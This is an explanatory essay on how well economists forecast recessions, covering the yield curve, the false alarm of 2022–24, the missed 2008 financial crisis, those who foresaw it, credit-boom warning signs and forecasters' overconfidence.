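Most of the panel's correct warnings came too late to prepare for a recession. In *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?*, Rekenthaler found ten occasions since 1968 when the average probability of a fall in GDP in the next quarter rose above 30 percent. Eight matched recessions, and the other two, in 1988 and 2022, were false alarms. But the probability usually passed 30 percent after the recession had begun. In August 1990, a month after a recession started, the forecasters put it at 17.9 percent, and they didn't raise it to 41.5 percent until November. A threshold of 20 percent would have given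 earlier warnings of the recessions that began in 1980 and 2007, but also several more false alarms.

### The yield curve

The slope of the yield curve has predicted recessions better than the panel several quarters ahead. The curve plots the interest rates on government bonds against the time until the government repays them. Its slope, a widely published number called the term spread, is usually the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate. Long-term rates are normally higher than short-term rates, but they fall below them, inverting the curve, when investors expect the central bank to cut rates sharply, as it tends to do in a recession. High short-term rates can also help cause a recession by discouraging borrowing.

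Economists turn the spread into a probability with a probit model:

probability of recession = Φ(a + b × spread)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. Researchers estimate a and b from past recessions, and b is negative because a lower spread means a higher risk of recession. If a were −0.5 and b were −0.7, a spread of 2 points would give a probability of 3 percent, and a spread of −1 would give 58 percent.

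Rudebusch and Williams (*Forecasting Recessions*, 2008) showed that a model based on the yield spread predicted recessions a few quarters ahead better than the panel in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) did. The result held when Croushore and Marsten (*The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, 2014) repeated the test with the 2007–09 recession included and with different starting dates and data vintages. Coe and Vahey (*Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, 2025) extended the test to the end of 2023 and found that the spread still did relatively well at the longer horizons, as did a measure of financial conditions.

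This reflects worse on forecasters than the missed recessions alone. They could look up the spread every day, so their forecasts were inefficient and at least some of the risk they missed was foreseeable.

However, the rule's reputation is a little inflated. Campbell Harvey, the economist who first identified the signal in the 1980s, said in January 2023 that it had forecast all eight recessions since 1968 without a false alarm, according to investingLive's *Economist who invented the yield curve recession indicator says it different* (2023). That count leaves out the most prominent failure before 1968. *Does the Yield Curve Predict Output?* describes an inversion in 1966 that was followed by slower growth but no official recession, though Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz did count one.

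### The recession that did not come

In 2022 forecasters made the opposite mistake, predicting a recession that did not come. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly, and in late October the American yield curve inverted. That month, economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* put the probability of a recession within a year at 63 percent on average, and a Bloomberg model put it at 100 percent. Cyprus Mail's *Recession or recession-ish?* (2022) reports that many economists expected a mild recession in 2023. One of them, Joe Davis of the investment company Vanguard, called it the "Zoom recession" because he expected it to hit technology and a few other industries hardest. The Fed's policymakers did not explicitly forecast a recession.

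No recession came, and early figures showed American GDP growing by 2.5 percent in 2023. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 63 percent gets a penalty of 0.63² = 0.40, while someone who says 15 percent every year gets 0.02. One year cannot show that the economists were badly calibrated, because events with a true probability of 63 percent fail to happen 37 percent of the time. But the 100 percent forecast was wrong because it allowed no chance of avoiding a recession, and its penalty under the logarithmic score is infinite.

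Deutsche Bank's economists forecast that rising interest rates would cause a mild American recession the following year. TheMoneyIllusion's *Our first mini-recession?* points out that this would be the country's first "mini-recession", even though business cycle models suggest that small recessions should be more common than large ones. Forecasters may have chosen a mild recession partly because it was a compromise between a slump and continued growth.

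In November 2022 the Bank of England forecast that British GDP would keep falling until the middle of 2024 and that unemployment would rise above 6 percent. Growth was very weak, and early figures showed small falls in GDP in the last two quarters of 2023, which meets the press's definition of a recession. But the long slump did not happen, and unemployment stayed below 5 percent throughout 2024. The Bank's assumption about interest rates proved roughly right, so it does not explain the error.

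Harvey suspected early on that the American signal was false, and said so in the same interview in which he praised its record. The credit for this belongs to him rather than to his rule, which he was overriding. ArcaMax later reported several explanations for why the recession had not come, including the healthy finances of households and companies, the boom in AI investment, and government spending that Harvey called unusually large. All three are plausible, but reasons for growth are easy to list once the growth has happened.

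### Can a better model explain the false alarm?

Chinn (2026), in *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, tested how much the episode had damaged the yield curve's record. His model uses the spread and the short-term interest rate, and signals a recession when the probability of one exceeds 33 percent. Estimated on data from 1960 to 2018, it predicted every recession since 1960 except the pandemic one, and gave a false alarm for 2024. With the latest data added, it still gave the false alarm and also missed the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. The newer data weaken the estimated link between the spread and recessions because they include a recession that the spread could not have predicted and an inversion without a recession.

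In *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (Econbrowser, October 2026), Chinn described research in which he and Laurent Ferrara try to explain the failure. They considered several explanations and added a variable to the model for each. In the table, a higher pseudo-R² means a better fit, and an alarm means a probability above 40 percent.

| American model | Pseudo-R² | Result |
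|---|---|---|
| Spread, data to 2019 | 0.33 | False alarm for 2024 |
| Spread, all data | 0.26 | False alarm for 2024 |
| Adding expected change in unemployment | Almost unchanged | No alarm for 2024, but misses 2008–09 |
| Adding debt service ratio | 0.57 | No alarm for 2024, catches 1990–91 and 2008–09 |

The debt service ratio is the share of income that households and firms need for interest and debt repayments. It is a plausible addition because a rise in interest rates does less harm if people owe little or have fixed the rate on their loans. Many American homeowners had fixed theirs when mortgage rates were low. Allowing for the term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds, made little difference.

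One objection is that economists can always find some variable that removes a false alarm after the fact. The blogger New Deal democrat (2024), in *Why has the inverted yield curve failed?*, worries about such "just so" indicators unless they have a good economic rationale or make a testable prediction about the future. Chinn and Ferrara have a partial answer. Other economists had already proposed the ratio in 2020, before the false alarm, and a model that includes it and uses only data from before 2020 signals the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09 but none for 2024.

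Results from other countries are mixed. In Germany, the term spread implied a 70 percent chance of recession, and adding the debt service ratio again removes the warning, according to Econbrowser's *What Did the German Term Spread Predict for 2024?* (2026). But whether that warning was false is debatable. An IMF working paper describes a "pronounced recession" in Germany in 2023–24, while neither the German Council of Economic Experts nor ECRI, an American institute that dates recessions, has declared one.

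The new model does worse for Canada. Econbrowser's *The Canadian Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) reports that the model falsely predicts a recession in 2024, even with the debt service ratio included. The simple spread model, estimated on pre-pandemic data, also missed Canada's 2008 recession.

The original model may also have been sound. If the probability of a recession was 70 percent, there was a 30 percent chance of avoiding one. Investors are still interested in the signal. In September 2026, Phillips wrote in *Why the Treasury yield curve is important* that they were discussing the curve again because of its strong record.

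### A forecast to score later

Economists have recently made recession forecasts that will be easy to check. In a survey run with the *Financial Times*, the Kent Clark Center (2026) at the University of Chicago's Booth School asks macroeconomists for the probability that the next American recession will start in each of several periods. Under the survey's rules, the National Bureau of Economic Research's committee decides the start date, which prevents arguments about definitions.

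Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes survey results published in December 2026, in which the most likely start of the next recession was 2029 or later and the most likely cause was a collapse in AI spending. Chinn notes that such a collapse would be hard to separate from a stock market crash, because technology companies make up between a third and a half of the S&P 500's value.

The panel's answer of "2029 or later" is less optimistic than it sounds because it covers an unlimited number of years. The United States had eight recessions between 1968 and 2023, or about one every seven years. If 2027 and 2028 each have a one-in-seven chance of a recession starting, the chance that none starts before 2029 is (6/7)², or 73 percent. Someone who had read no economic news could therefore have given the same answer.

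One can test for skill by turning each economist's answers into yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose an economist gives a 10 percent chance that a recession will start by the end of 2027 and a 35 percent chance that one will start by the end of 2028. If a recession starts in the middle of 2028, the first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.10² = 0.01 and the second gets (0.35 − 1)² = 0.42. The one-in-seven rule gives probabilities of 14 and 27 percent, which would score 0.02 and 0.54, so the economist would do better. If no recession starts by the end of 2028, the economist would score 0.01 and 0.12 and the rule would score 0.02 and 0.07, so the rule would do better overall. The final scores may not be known until well into 2029, because the committee often takes months to date a recession.

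### Are recessions unpredictable in principle?

Some recessions start with shocks that no economic data could reveal a year ahead. The pandemic is the clearest example. Loungani and Trehan suggest that American GDP might not have fallen in 2001 without the terrorist attacks of 11 September, although the economy was already sluggish.

Recessions also do not arrive on a schedule. American expansions between the Second World War and 2001 lasted from one to ten years. The longest ended in 2001, and even after ten years its end surprised the SPF panel (Drautzburg 2020). Research cited by Loungani and Trehan found that recessions become more likely to end as they get older, but expansions do not. This helps explain why forecasters are better at predicting recoveries than recessions.

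Miller (2021), in *Unpredictable Recessions*, looked for signs that investors can foresee recessions further ahead. Today's rates on two-year and five-year bonds imply a rate for the three years in between. Similar calculations give the term spread that markets imply for a future date. If investors knew that a recession was coming in three years, this forward spread should be unusually low.

Miller tested how well forward spreads predict recessions, using American data from 1971 to January 2019. He measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen month before a recession than to a randomly chosen other month. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The forward spread for six quarters ahead scored 0.7 at predicting a recession in the year after that. The spread for two years ahead scored only slightly above 0.5, and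 later ones were mostly no better than today's ordinary spread. Miller concludes that recessions are not predictable in the longer term.

That goes further than the evidence allows. His test shows that one set of bond prices contains little information about distant recessions, but investors may have overlooked something, just as professional forecasters seem to have overlooked the yield curve. Still, the test puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to know about a recession three years away.

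Forecasts at shorter horizons probably don't yet use all the information they could. In *Does Uncertainty Really Predict Recessions?*, Hathhorn, Jackson and Owyang found that adding measures of economic uncertainty to a set of financial variables improved recession forecasts in real time, and that adding a current indicator such as GDP growth improved them further. *The Economics of Walking About and Predicting US Downturns* reports that large falls in consumers' expectations preceded every American recession since the 1980s, by up to 18 months. But the paper, written in 2021, also took a recent fall in expectations as a sign that the United States was entering a recession that autumn, and it was not. Because there have been so few recessions, economists can easily find an indicator that fits all the past ones but doesn't predict the next.

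Faster and more reliable data would help most with recessions that have already begun. Forecasters often fail to recognise even these. In 35 of the 153 recessions in An and colleagues' study, the consensus forecast in October of the recession year was still for growth.

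## Why did economists miss the 2008 financial crisis, and did anyone foresee it?

American house prices stopped rising in 2006. Lenders had given many mortgages to "subprime" borrowers, people with poor credit records, and banks had bundled the loans into securities that they sold around the world or kept. When borrowers began to default, nobody could tell which banks would bear the losses, so from August 2007 banks grew reluctant to lend to one another. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. The American recession, which had begun in December 2007, became the worst since the 1930s.

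People who say economists missed the crisis may mean that economists did not see how fragile the financial system was, did not predict when it would break, or underestimated the recession even after the crisis had begun. Most economists failed in all three ways, but failing to predict the timing is much easier to excuse than the other two failures.

### What did forecasters miss?

Before the crisis, many officials believed that the financial system had become safer. In *No One Saw This Coming*, Bezemer (2009) quotes an October 2005 speech by Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who said that complex new products had helped to create a "far more flexible, efficient, and hence resilient financial system". In *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, a review of his own institution's record, Potter (2011) admits that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied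 house prices and found no convincing evidence that they were too high. These economists also paid little attention to the rapid growth of new kinds of mortgage. In March 2007 Greenspan's successor, Ben Bernanke, said that the damage from subprime lending seemed likely to be contained.

Forecasters also failed to predict the timing. Bloomberg's *What Are Economists Getting Wrong Today?* (2018) reports that the consensus predicted none of the 49 national recessions of 2009 a year in advance. According to *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* (Ahir and Loungani, 2014), even by September 2008, the month Lehman failed, the consensus did not forecast a fall in GDP for any of those countries. Forecasters did see a rising risk in the United States. In August 2008 the SPF panel put the chance that output would fall in the fourth quarter at 47 percent, up from 30 percent three months before (*Philadelphia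 Fed Forecast*, 2008), though this estimate covered mild declines as well as severe ones.

The table shows how slowly American forecasters recognised the depth of the recession. The figures for the New York Fed's staff come from Potter, the ranges covering most Federal Reserve policymakers' forecasts come from the Fed's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2008), and the SPF figures come from the Philadelphia Fed's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market* (2009). All figures are percentages, and the actual growth figures are those published by 2011.

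| Forecast | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2008, New York Fed staff | October 2007 | 2.6 | −3.3 |
| Growth in 2008, Fed policymakers | June 2008 | 1.0 to 1.6 | −3.3 |
| The same | October 2008 | 0.0 to 0.3 | −3.3 |
| Unemployment in late 2009, Fed policymakers | June 2008 | 5.3 to 5.8 | about 10 |
| The same | October 2008 | 7.1 to 7.6 | about 10 |
| Growth in early 2009 (annual rate), SPF | November 2008 | −1.1 | −6.7 |
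| The same | February 2009 | −5.2 | −6.7 |

The New York Fed's forecast for growth in 2008 was off by 5.9 percentage points. Based on forecast errors from 1986 to 2006, there was about a 70 percent chance that it would be off by no more than 1.3 points. Part of the error comes from later revisions to the official figures, which at first showed only a mild fall in output that year.

Unemployment figures are hardly ever revised, so they give a fairer test. In April 2008 the New York Fed's staff forecast an unemployment rate for the end of 2009 that was 4.4 percentage points too low, an error of more than six million people. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution with the same spread as in the calm years, this one would be six standard deviations from zero. An error that large should almost never happen, so the calm years were probably a bad guide to the risks.

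The staff considered worse outcomes than their main forecast, but until November 2008 they never put the chance of a recession as deep as the actual one above 15 percent. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the bank, pointed out that American share prices had fallen about as far as in countries that went on to have depressions. Taking this into account raised the estimate to about 50 percent. At the Fed's policy meeting the day after Lehman failed, one speaker still expected only "a period of quite slow growth", according to the transcript in Bloomberg's *Why So Many Economic Forecasters Missed the Great Recession*.

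### The Queen's question

On 5 November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II opened a new building at the London School of Economics, where the economist Luis Garicano showed her a display about the crisis. She asked why nobody had noticed it coming. Garicano replied that at every stage someone had been relying on somebody else and that "everyone thought they were doing the right thing".

The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a forum on her question the following June. In July the economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy sent her a summary. In *The Global Financial Crisis*, Besley and Hennessy (2009) wrote that many people had foreseen the crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and ferocity. One large bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, yet most risk calculations covered only part of the financial system. Besley and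 Hennessy called the outcome "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people".

This is a fair description of the failure but hardly an explanation. It also spreads the blame thinly, which is unsurprising since the forum included senior people from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulator.

In August, ten economists sent the Queen a rival letter, reproduced in *Letter to the Queen* (Hodgson, 2009). They agreed with much of the first letter but objected that it did not criticise economists' training, which they thought put mathematical technique ahead of history, psychology and knowledge of real institutions. They cited an American Economic Association commission that had warned in 1991 of graduates who were "idiot savants skilled in technique but innocent of real economic issues".

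The ten had warned about the state of their profession, but in their letter they do not claim to have predicted the crisis or offer evidence that economists with a broader education predicted it more often. Their best point is that economists should have paid more attention to warnings that came without numbers, such as those from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation in Basel that serves central banks.

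Some such warnings came from within the British government, as Besley and Hennessy told the Queen in a second letter, the British Academy's *Financial and Economic Horizon-Scanning* (2010). Defence ministry staff had written in 2003 that economic shocks would spread more easily between countries, and a government science unit had examined the dangers of securitisation (turning loans into tradable securities) in 2006. No institution had the job of combining this work. Besley and Hennessy ended the letter by suggesting that the Queen request a monthly summary of economic risks, since officials would find it hard to refuse her.

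### Which explanations hold up?

Most of the main models that central banks used before the crisis had no realistic financial sector. The standard type, a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, simulates households and firms that plan ahead in an economy that tends to return to balance after random shocks. Potter says his colleagues gave too little weight to a vicious circle in which losses make banks lend less, spending falls, and more borrowers default.

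Economists did have models of such problems. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, points out in The National's *Why the experts failed to foresee the crisis* (2011) that academics had studied liquidity shortages, reckless bankers and irrational booms in great detail. VoxEU's *Economists, economics, and the crisis* adds that the models used for policy never incorporated research on banks' balance sheets. Better models might therefore have helped, but many private forecasters who relied mainly on judgement and simpler statistical methods also missed the crisis.

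*Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (Liberty Street Economics, 2018) reports that the New York Fed's DSGE model was about as accurate as private forecasters after the recession, and more accurate on growth than the median forecast of Fed policymakers. However, predicting a slow recovery from a known crisis is a different task from predicting the crisis.

Faith in markets is another common explanation. Potter concedes that assuming markets were efficient made his colleagues less aware of the risks, and Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 of his "shocked disbelief". Rajan replies that economists who distrust markets, including behavioural economists and those on the left, did not as a group predict the crisis either. These views can both be right, because faith in markets may explain why regulators left banks alone without explaining why so few critics of markets foresaw the crisis.

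Many prominent economists predicted a different crisis from the one that happened. The United States was importing far more than it exported, and Asian governments were lending it much of the difference. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis* recounts these economists' fear that China would sell its American assets, sending the dollar down and American interest rates up. In 2008, investors instead rushed to buy American government bonds, and the dollar rose.

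These economists were watching net flows of money between countries, which can hide large risks. Suppose European banks borrow $500 billion from American funds and spend it all on American mortgage securities. The net flow is zero, but if the securities lose value, the banks may be unable to repay their lenders. To see this danger, an economist had to look at what banks owned and owed, and few macroeconomists did.

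Rajan thinks economists missed the crisis because they had become too specialised. Macroeconomists did not follow research on banking or property, and academic careers rewarded narrow, careful work over attempts to connect fields. He adds that many academics avoided forecasting, and that many "simply were not paying attention". In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Why Economists Failed to Predict the Financial Crisis*, the Nobel laureate George Akerlof also blames specialisation. Potter later recalled that the New York Fed's researchers could have worked more productively with its bank supervisors (Yale Program on Financial Stability, 2022).

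This is the most convincing account of why economists overlooked the system's fragility, though it rests on insiders' recollections, and nobody has measured whether generalists did better. It does less to explain the forecasts made after Lehman failed, when every economist was paying attention to banks.

Incentives probably mattered less. Some academics earned money from banks, but Rajan observes, informally and without figures, that those without such ties were no better at forecasting the crisis. Ahir and Loungani suggest that forecasters may lose more from wrongly predicting a recession than they gain from correctly predicting one. That could explain some of the reluctance to predict a recession in 2007, but gloomy forecasts were common by late 2008, and forecasters still underestimated the downturn.

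### When the long-run average shifts

Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, show that standard forecasting models go badly wrong when the long-run average of the quantity they forecast shifts unexpectedly. This explanation for missing the crisis does not depend on what economists believed about banks.

Take a simple autoregression for a quantity x:

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + random shock

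If μ is 10 and ρ is 0.8, the long-run average is μ ÷ (1 − ρ) = 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50. When x is not 50, the best forecast is that it will move a fifth of the way back in the next period. Most models of the whole economy are far more complicated, but they also forecast a return to a long-run average or path.

If ρ falls to 0.4 and nobody notices, the long-run average drops to 10 ÷ 0.6 = 16.7, but the model's forecasts still head back towards 50. The table uses Hendry and Mizon's values for μ and ρ, starts from x = 50 and leaves out the random shocks. Their alternative, the "adaptive" forecast, adds 0.8 times the latest change in x to the latest value of x.

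| Periods after the shift | Outturn | Standard forecast | Error | Adaptive forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 50.0 | −20.0 | 50.0 | −20.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 34.0 | −12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 27.6 | −8.8 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 25.0 | −7.5 | 16.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 24.0 | −7.0 | 16.5 | 0.5 |

From the second period on, every standard forecast shows x recovering from its latest value, but x keeps falling. The adaptive forecast includes no return to a fixed average, so its errors soon shrink.

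A model's forecasts can hold up after large changes in the economy if the long-run average stays the same. In another simulation, Hendry and Mizon added a second variable that contributed 10 to x on average, and left it out of the forecasting model. They then halved ρ as before and raised μ from 10 to 50. The long-run average was (10 + 10) ÷ 0.2 = 100 before the change and (50 + 10) ÷ 0.6 = 100 after it. The model was wrong in almost every respect, but its forecasts showed no obvious failure.

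They also tried both methods on British GDP. Their standard model, estimated on data from 1989 to 2007, was roughly:

growth = 1.2 + 0.54 × previous growth

This implies a long-run average of 1.2 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.6 percent, so the model kept forecasting a return to normal growth during the slump. The adaptive method roughly halved the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the first five forecasts from the start of 2008. It is less accurate in normal times because it responds too strongly to random changes. In a simulation without any shift, its RMSE was 1.0, compared with 0.87 for the standard method.

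The argument explains well why forecasters kept underestimating the recession after it had begun, but not why they failed to see the shift coming. When the shift comes, the adaptive method makes the same initial error as the standard one. Hendry and Mizon acknowledge that predicting the shift would take a different kind of model and different information.

VoxEU's *Why DSGEs crash during crises* extends the criticism to the theory behind DSGE models, in which people plan using probabilities assumed to stay the same. If someone secretly swaps a fair coin for one that lands heads 60 percent of the time, a person who still expects 50 percent will be wrong on average. The blogger longandvariable, in *[nerdy] Reply to Hendry and Mizon*, objects that this applies only to models with fixed parameters, and that economists also have models whose parameters change over time. Such models may adjust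 faster after a shift, but only once it shows up in the data.

Hendry and Mizon also conclude that forecasting success is not a reliable test of whether a model describes the economy correctly. In their simulations, an accurate model's forecasts failed after the average shifted, while a badly wrong model forecast well when the average stayed the same.

### Who saw it coming?

Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, searched for people who had predicted the crisis. To be included, analysts had to have made the prediction publicly themselves, explained how they reached it, linked a fall in property prices to a recession, and given some indication of timing. Twelve people qualified: Dean Baker, Wynne Godley, Fred Harrison, Michael Hudson, Eric Janszen, Steve Keen, Jakob Madsen, Jens Sørensen, Kurt Richebächer, Nouriel Roubini, Peter Schiff and Robert Shiller.

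Bezemer argues that the twelve people he credits with predicting the crisis were not just lucky, because lucky guessers would have little theory in common. All twelve worried about debt and distinguished between wealth from rising asset prices and wealth from production. But a search for people who predicted a debt crisis will mostly find people who worry about debt. Bezemer did not count those who reasoned the same way and were wrong, so his list cannot show how reliable that reasoning is.

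Some of the predictions on the list were also less accurate than they look. Baker forecast that the American economy would shrink by 0.7 percent in 2007, but it grew by about 2 percent. Richebächer wrote in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst in the foreseeable future, but house prices rose for another five years. Keen wrote in December 2006 that a recession in Australia was unavoidable and might already have started. In June 2009, Bezemer supported this with official forecasts that Australian GDP would fall that year. GDP grew instead, and Australia was one of the few rich countries to avoid a recession.

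Harrison's timing was the most impressive. He believed that property prices follow an 18-year cycle, and predicted that the British market would turn at the end of 2007 or early in 2008, which it did. In 1983 he had forecast a recession in the leading industrial economies in 1992, close to when several had one. Two successes are limited evidence, but the cycle can be tested again at its next turning point, due around the end of 2025 or early 2026.

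Rajan is not on the list, because he gave no date. In August 2005, when he was chief economist of the IMF, he presented "Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?" to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He recounts in *Fault Lines* that he told them people in finance earned large rewards for profits and suffered only small penalties for losses. This encouraged firms to trade complex products that usually paid well but could occasionally fail spectacularly, such as credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's default. He also warned that banks might stop trusting and lending to one another.

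Rajan's warning was probably the best description of what went wrong, but it identified a vulnerability without giving a date or probability for a crisis. He has made few dated forecasts that could be scored, and he told Bloomberg in 2018 that economists have "very modest abilities" to predict crises.

Shiller, a Yale economist, had helped create the main index of American house prices. In 2005 he wrote that further rises in share and house prices could lead to large falls and possibly a worldwide recession. He called this outcome "not inevitable" but a more serious risk than most people recognised. In August 2006 he and Karl Case warned of defaults, trouble in financial markets and "a possible recession sooner than most of us expected". He explained the rises by psychology, arguing that higher prices created enthusiasm that pushed them up further.

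Shiller had also published a book arguing that the stock market was overpriced in March 2000, the month it peaked. The timing was partly luck, since he had already told the Fed in December 1996 that shares were too expensive. He has been good at recognising high prices, but investors who sold at his first warning missed more than three years of large gains.

Roubini, an economist at New York University, came closest to describing the sequence of events. In the summer of 2005 he predicted that inflation-adjusted house prices would fall by at least 30 percent over three years. A year later he wrote that the housing slump alone could cause a recession and that the problems of subprime lenders might be an early sign of wider distress. That November he described how the slump would spread from construction to car makers, other manufacturers and finally shops. He expected a recession in 2007, and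 it began that December. House prices eventually fell by about as much as he had predicted, but more slowly.

Roubini's other forecasts are less impressive. In early 2005, he and Brad Setser warned that a dollar crisis was likely within two years, but none occurred. In September 2022 he predicted a long and ugly recession lasting through 2023, which also did not happen. His success in 2006 involved more than luck, because he gave a detailed mechanism in advance, but he has not predicted recessions reliably.

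Godley, a British economist at the Levy Economics Institute in New York State, used an accounting identity that must always hold:

private surplus = government deficit + current account surplus

The current account is mainly exports minus imports. If the government's deficit is 3 percent of GDP and the current account deficit is 6 percent, roughly as in the United States in 2006, the private surplus is 3 − 6 = −3 percent. Households and firms together spend 3 percent of GDP more than their income, so they must borrow or sell assets. Godley argued that household debt could not keep growing so fast, and that even a small slowdown in borrowing would sharply reduce spending.

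In April 2007 Godley and his colleagues forecast that American growth would slow almost to zero by 2008, then recover to about 3 percent in 2009–10. The Congressional Budget Office expected growth to average 2.85 percent from 2007 to 2010. Godley's team was much closer but still underestimated the recession. They were too pessimistic about unemployment, which they expected to rise and stay high, whereas it eventually fell below 4 percent. Godley had given similar warnings since at least 2000. The accounting identity shows how much the private sector is borrowing, but not when the borrowing will stop or whether banks will fail when it does.

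### Is a predictable crisis impossible?

Some economists argue that nobody could reliably have predicted the date of the crisis, because people who believed the forecast would have acted on it and changed the date. If everyone knew that a bank would fail in September, its depositors would withdraw their money in August, unless the government stepped in first.

Participants at the British Academy's second forum worried that a leaked warning of a run might cause one. They said that the Bank of England did not let its monthly briefing on world risks leave the building.

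Spaventa (2009), in *The Economists and the Crisis*, compares economists to seismologists, who cannot predict the time and place of the next earthquake. David Andolfatto, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, likened the demand for such predictions to asking for "the divine art of haruspicy", or fortune-telling from animal entrails. The Japanese blogger himaginary (2011) reproduced his comment, made on Potter's article, in *大不況はなぜ予測できなかったか*.

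These arguments excuse only the failure to predict the date. Seismologists can still map fault lines, and engineers can use the maps to decide where buildings need strengthening. Potter similarly replied to Andolfatto that even economists who assumed there would be a recession rarely predicted one so deep.

The debts were also visible, and the Levy Economics Institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming* argues that policymakers could have found the danger in data on balance sheets and lending. Potter accepts that his colleagues were wrong to wait for convincing evidence that houses were overpriced, and that a cautious policymaker would have acted on less evidence. In 2009 American regulators tested whether large banks had enough capital to survive a recession worse than the consensus forecast. They could have run the same test in 2006, assuming a large fall in house prices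 without having to predict one.

### Credit booms as a warning sign

Economists now have better evidence on how early they can detect this kind of danger. In 2002, six years before the crisis, BIS economists Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe proposed that unusually high credit and asset prices together could warn of banking crises. Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor later studied 14 countries from 1870 to 2008 and found that rapid credit growth over the previous five years helped to predict crises. Their model's area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well it distinguished crisis years from other years, was about 0.7, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

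Robin Greenwood and colleagues reported a stronger result in 2022, using data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. When credit and asset prices had both risen unusually fast over three years, the chance of a financial crisis in the next three years was about 40 percent, compared with about 7 percent when neither had. Roughly two-thirds of the crises followed a rapid rise in both.

A simplified example shows the hit and false alarm rates that these results imply. Suppose that 12 of 100 countries will have a crisis within three years. A signal that catches two-thirds of them has a hit rate of 67 percent and gives 8 correct alarms. If 40 percent of all alarms are correct, there must be 20 alarms, of which 12 are false. The false alarm rate is therefore 12 out of the 88 countries without a crisis, or about 14 percent.

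These signals may perform worse in practice. The crises around 2008 make up a large share of the sample and were closely connected, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent crises would. Researchers also chose their definitions of a boom after seeing many of the crises. Rajan agrees that rising debt and asset prices often come before a bust, but warns that these signals are not infallible. In 2016 a BIS measure of excess credit in China was about three times the level that the BIS considers dangerous. China's property market slumped from 2021, but this did not cause a run on its banks like that of 2008.

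A signal that is wrong more often than right can still be useful to a bank regulator. Suppose that making banks hold more capital reduces output by 1 unit and prevents 5 units of harm if a crisis comes. If a signal has a 40 percent chance of being right, acting on it prevents 0.4 × 5 = 2 units of harm on average, twice the lost output. At the normal 7 percent risk, the same action would prevent only 0.35 units on average and would not be worthwhile.

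## Do economists know how wrong they may be, and why are they slow to revise?

A forecaster whose central forecast is poor can still help users prepare for bad outcomes by giving an honest range. Economists are often accused of overprecision, which means stating ranges too narrow, or confidence too high, for the accuracy they achieve. The longest test of this comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), whose panellists divide 100 percent probability among several ranges. Here is an invented set of answers.

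| Inflation next year | Probability (percent) |
|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | 5 |
| 1.0 to 1.9 | 20 |
| 2.0 to 2.9 | 50 |
| 3.0 to 3.9 | 20 |
| 4.0 or more | 5 |

Sandy Campbell and Don Moore, of the University of California, Berkeley, examined 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. They counted a forecast as correct if the outcome fell in the range the forecaster had picked as most likely, and measured confidence by the probability the forecaster gave that range. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that forecasters were 53 percent confident on average but correct only 23 percent of the time. Even when they were 100 percent confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time.

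*Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, reports that Campbell and Moore found little optimistic bias among the forecasters. They split the data in two, explored one half, and gave priority to results that held in the other.

The test is fair in principle. Near misses should count as misses, because a well-calibrated forecaster who is 53 percent confident should be right 53 percent of the time. But several things could exaggerate the gap. If statisticians revise growth from 1.9 to 2.1 percent, a hit can become a miss. Using each person's highest probability also tends to select numbers that are too high by chance. And the 16,559 forecasts are much less evidence than they seem, because panellists' errors are so similar.

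### Overconfident about next year, cautious about this one

Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, used all of the probabilities instead of just the highest one. In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), he describes estimating the variance implied by each forecaster's answers from 1982 to 2022 and comparing it with the squared error:

ratio = squared forecast error ÷ stated variance

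If forecasters judge their own uncertainty correctly, this ratio averages 1. In the invented example, using the middle of each range, the mean is 2.5 percent and the variance is 0.8. If inflation is 3.2 percent, the squared error is 0.7² = 0.49, and dividing it by the variance gives a ratio of about 0.6. By this measure, the forecast that Campbell and Moore would count as wrong seems to slightly overstate the uncertainty.

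Del Negro found that when forecasters looked between one and two years ahead, their errors were on average two to four times as large as they expected. When they looked less than a year ahead, their errors were smaller than they expected. The evidence of overconfidence is strongest for growth forecasts more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the margin of error at every horizon includes the possibility that errors were as large as expected, so the data do not establish overconfidence.

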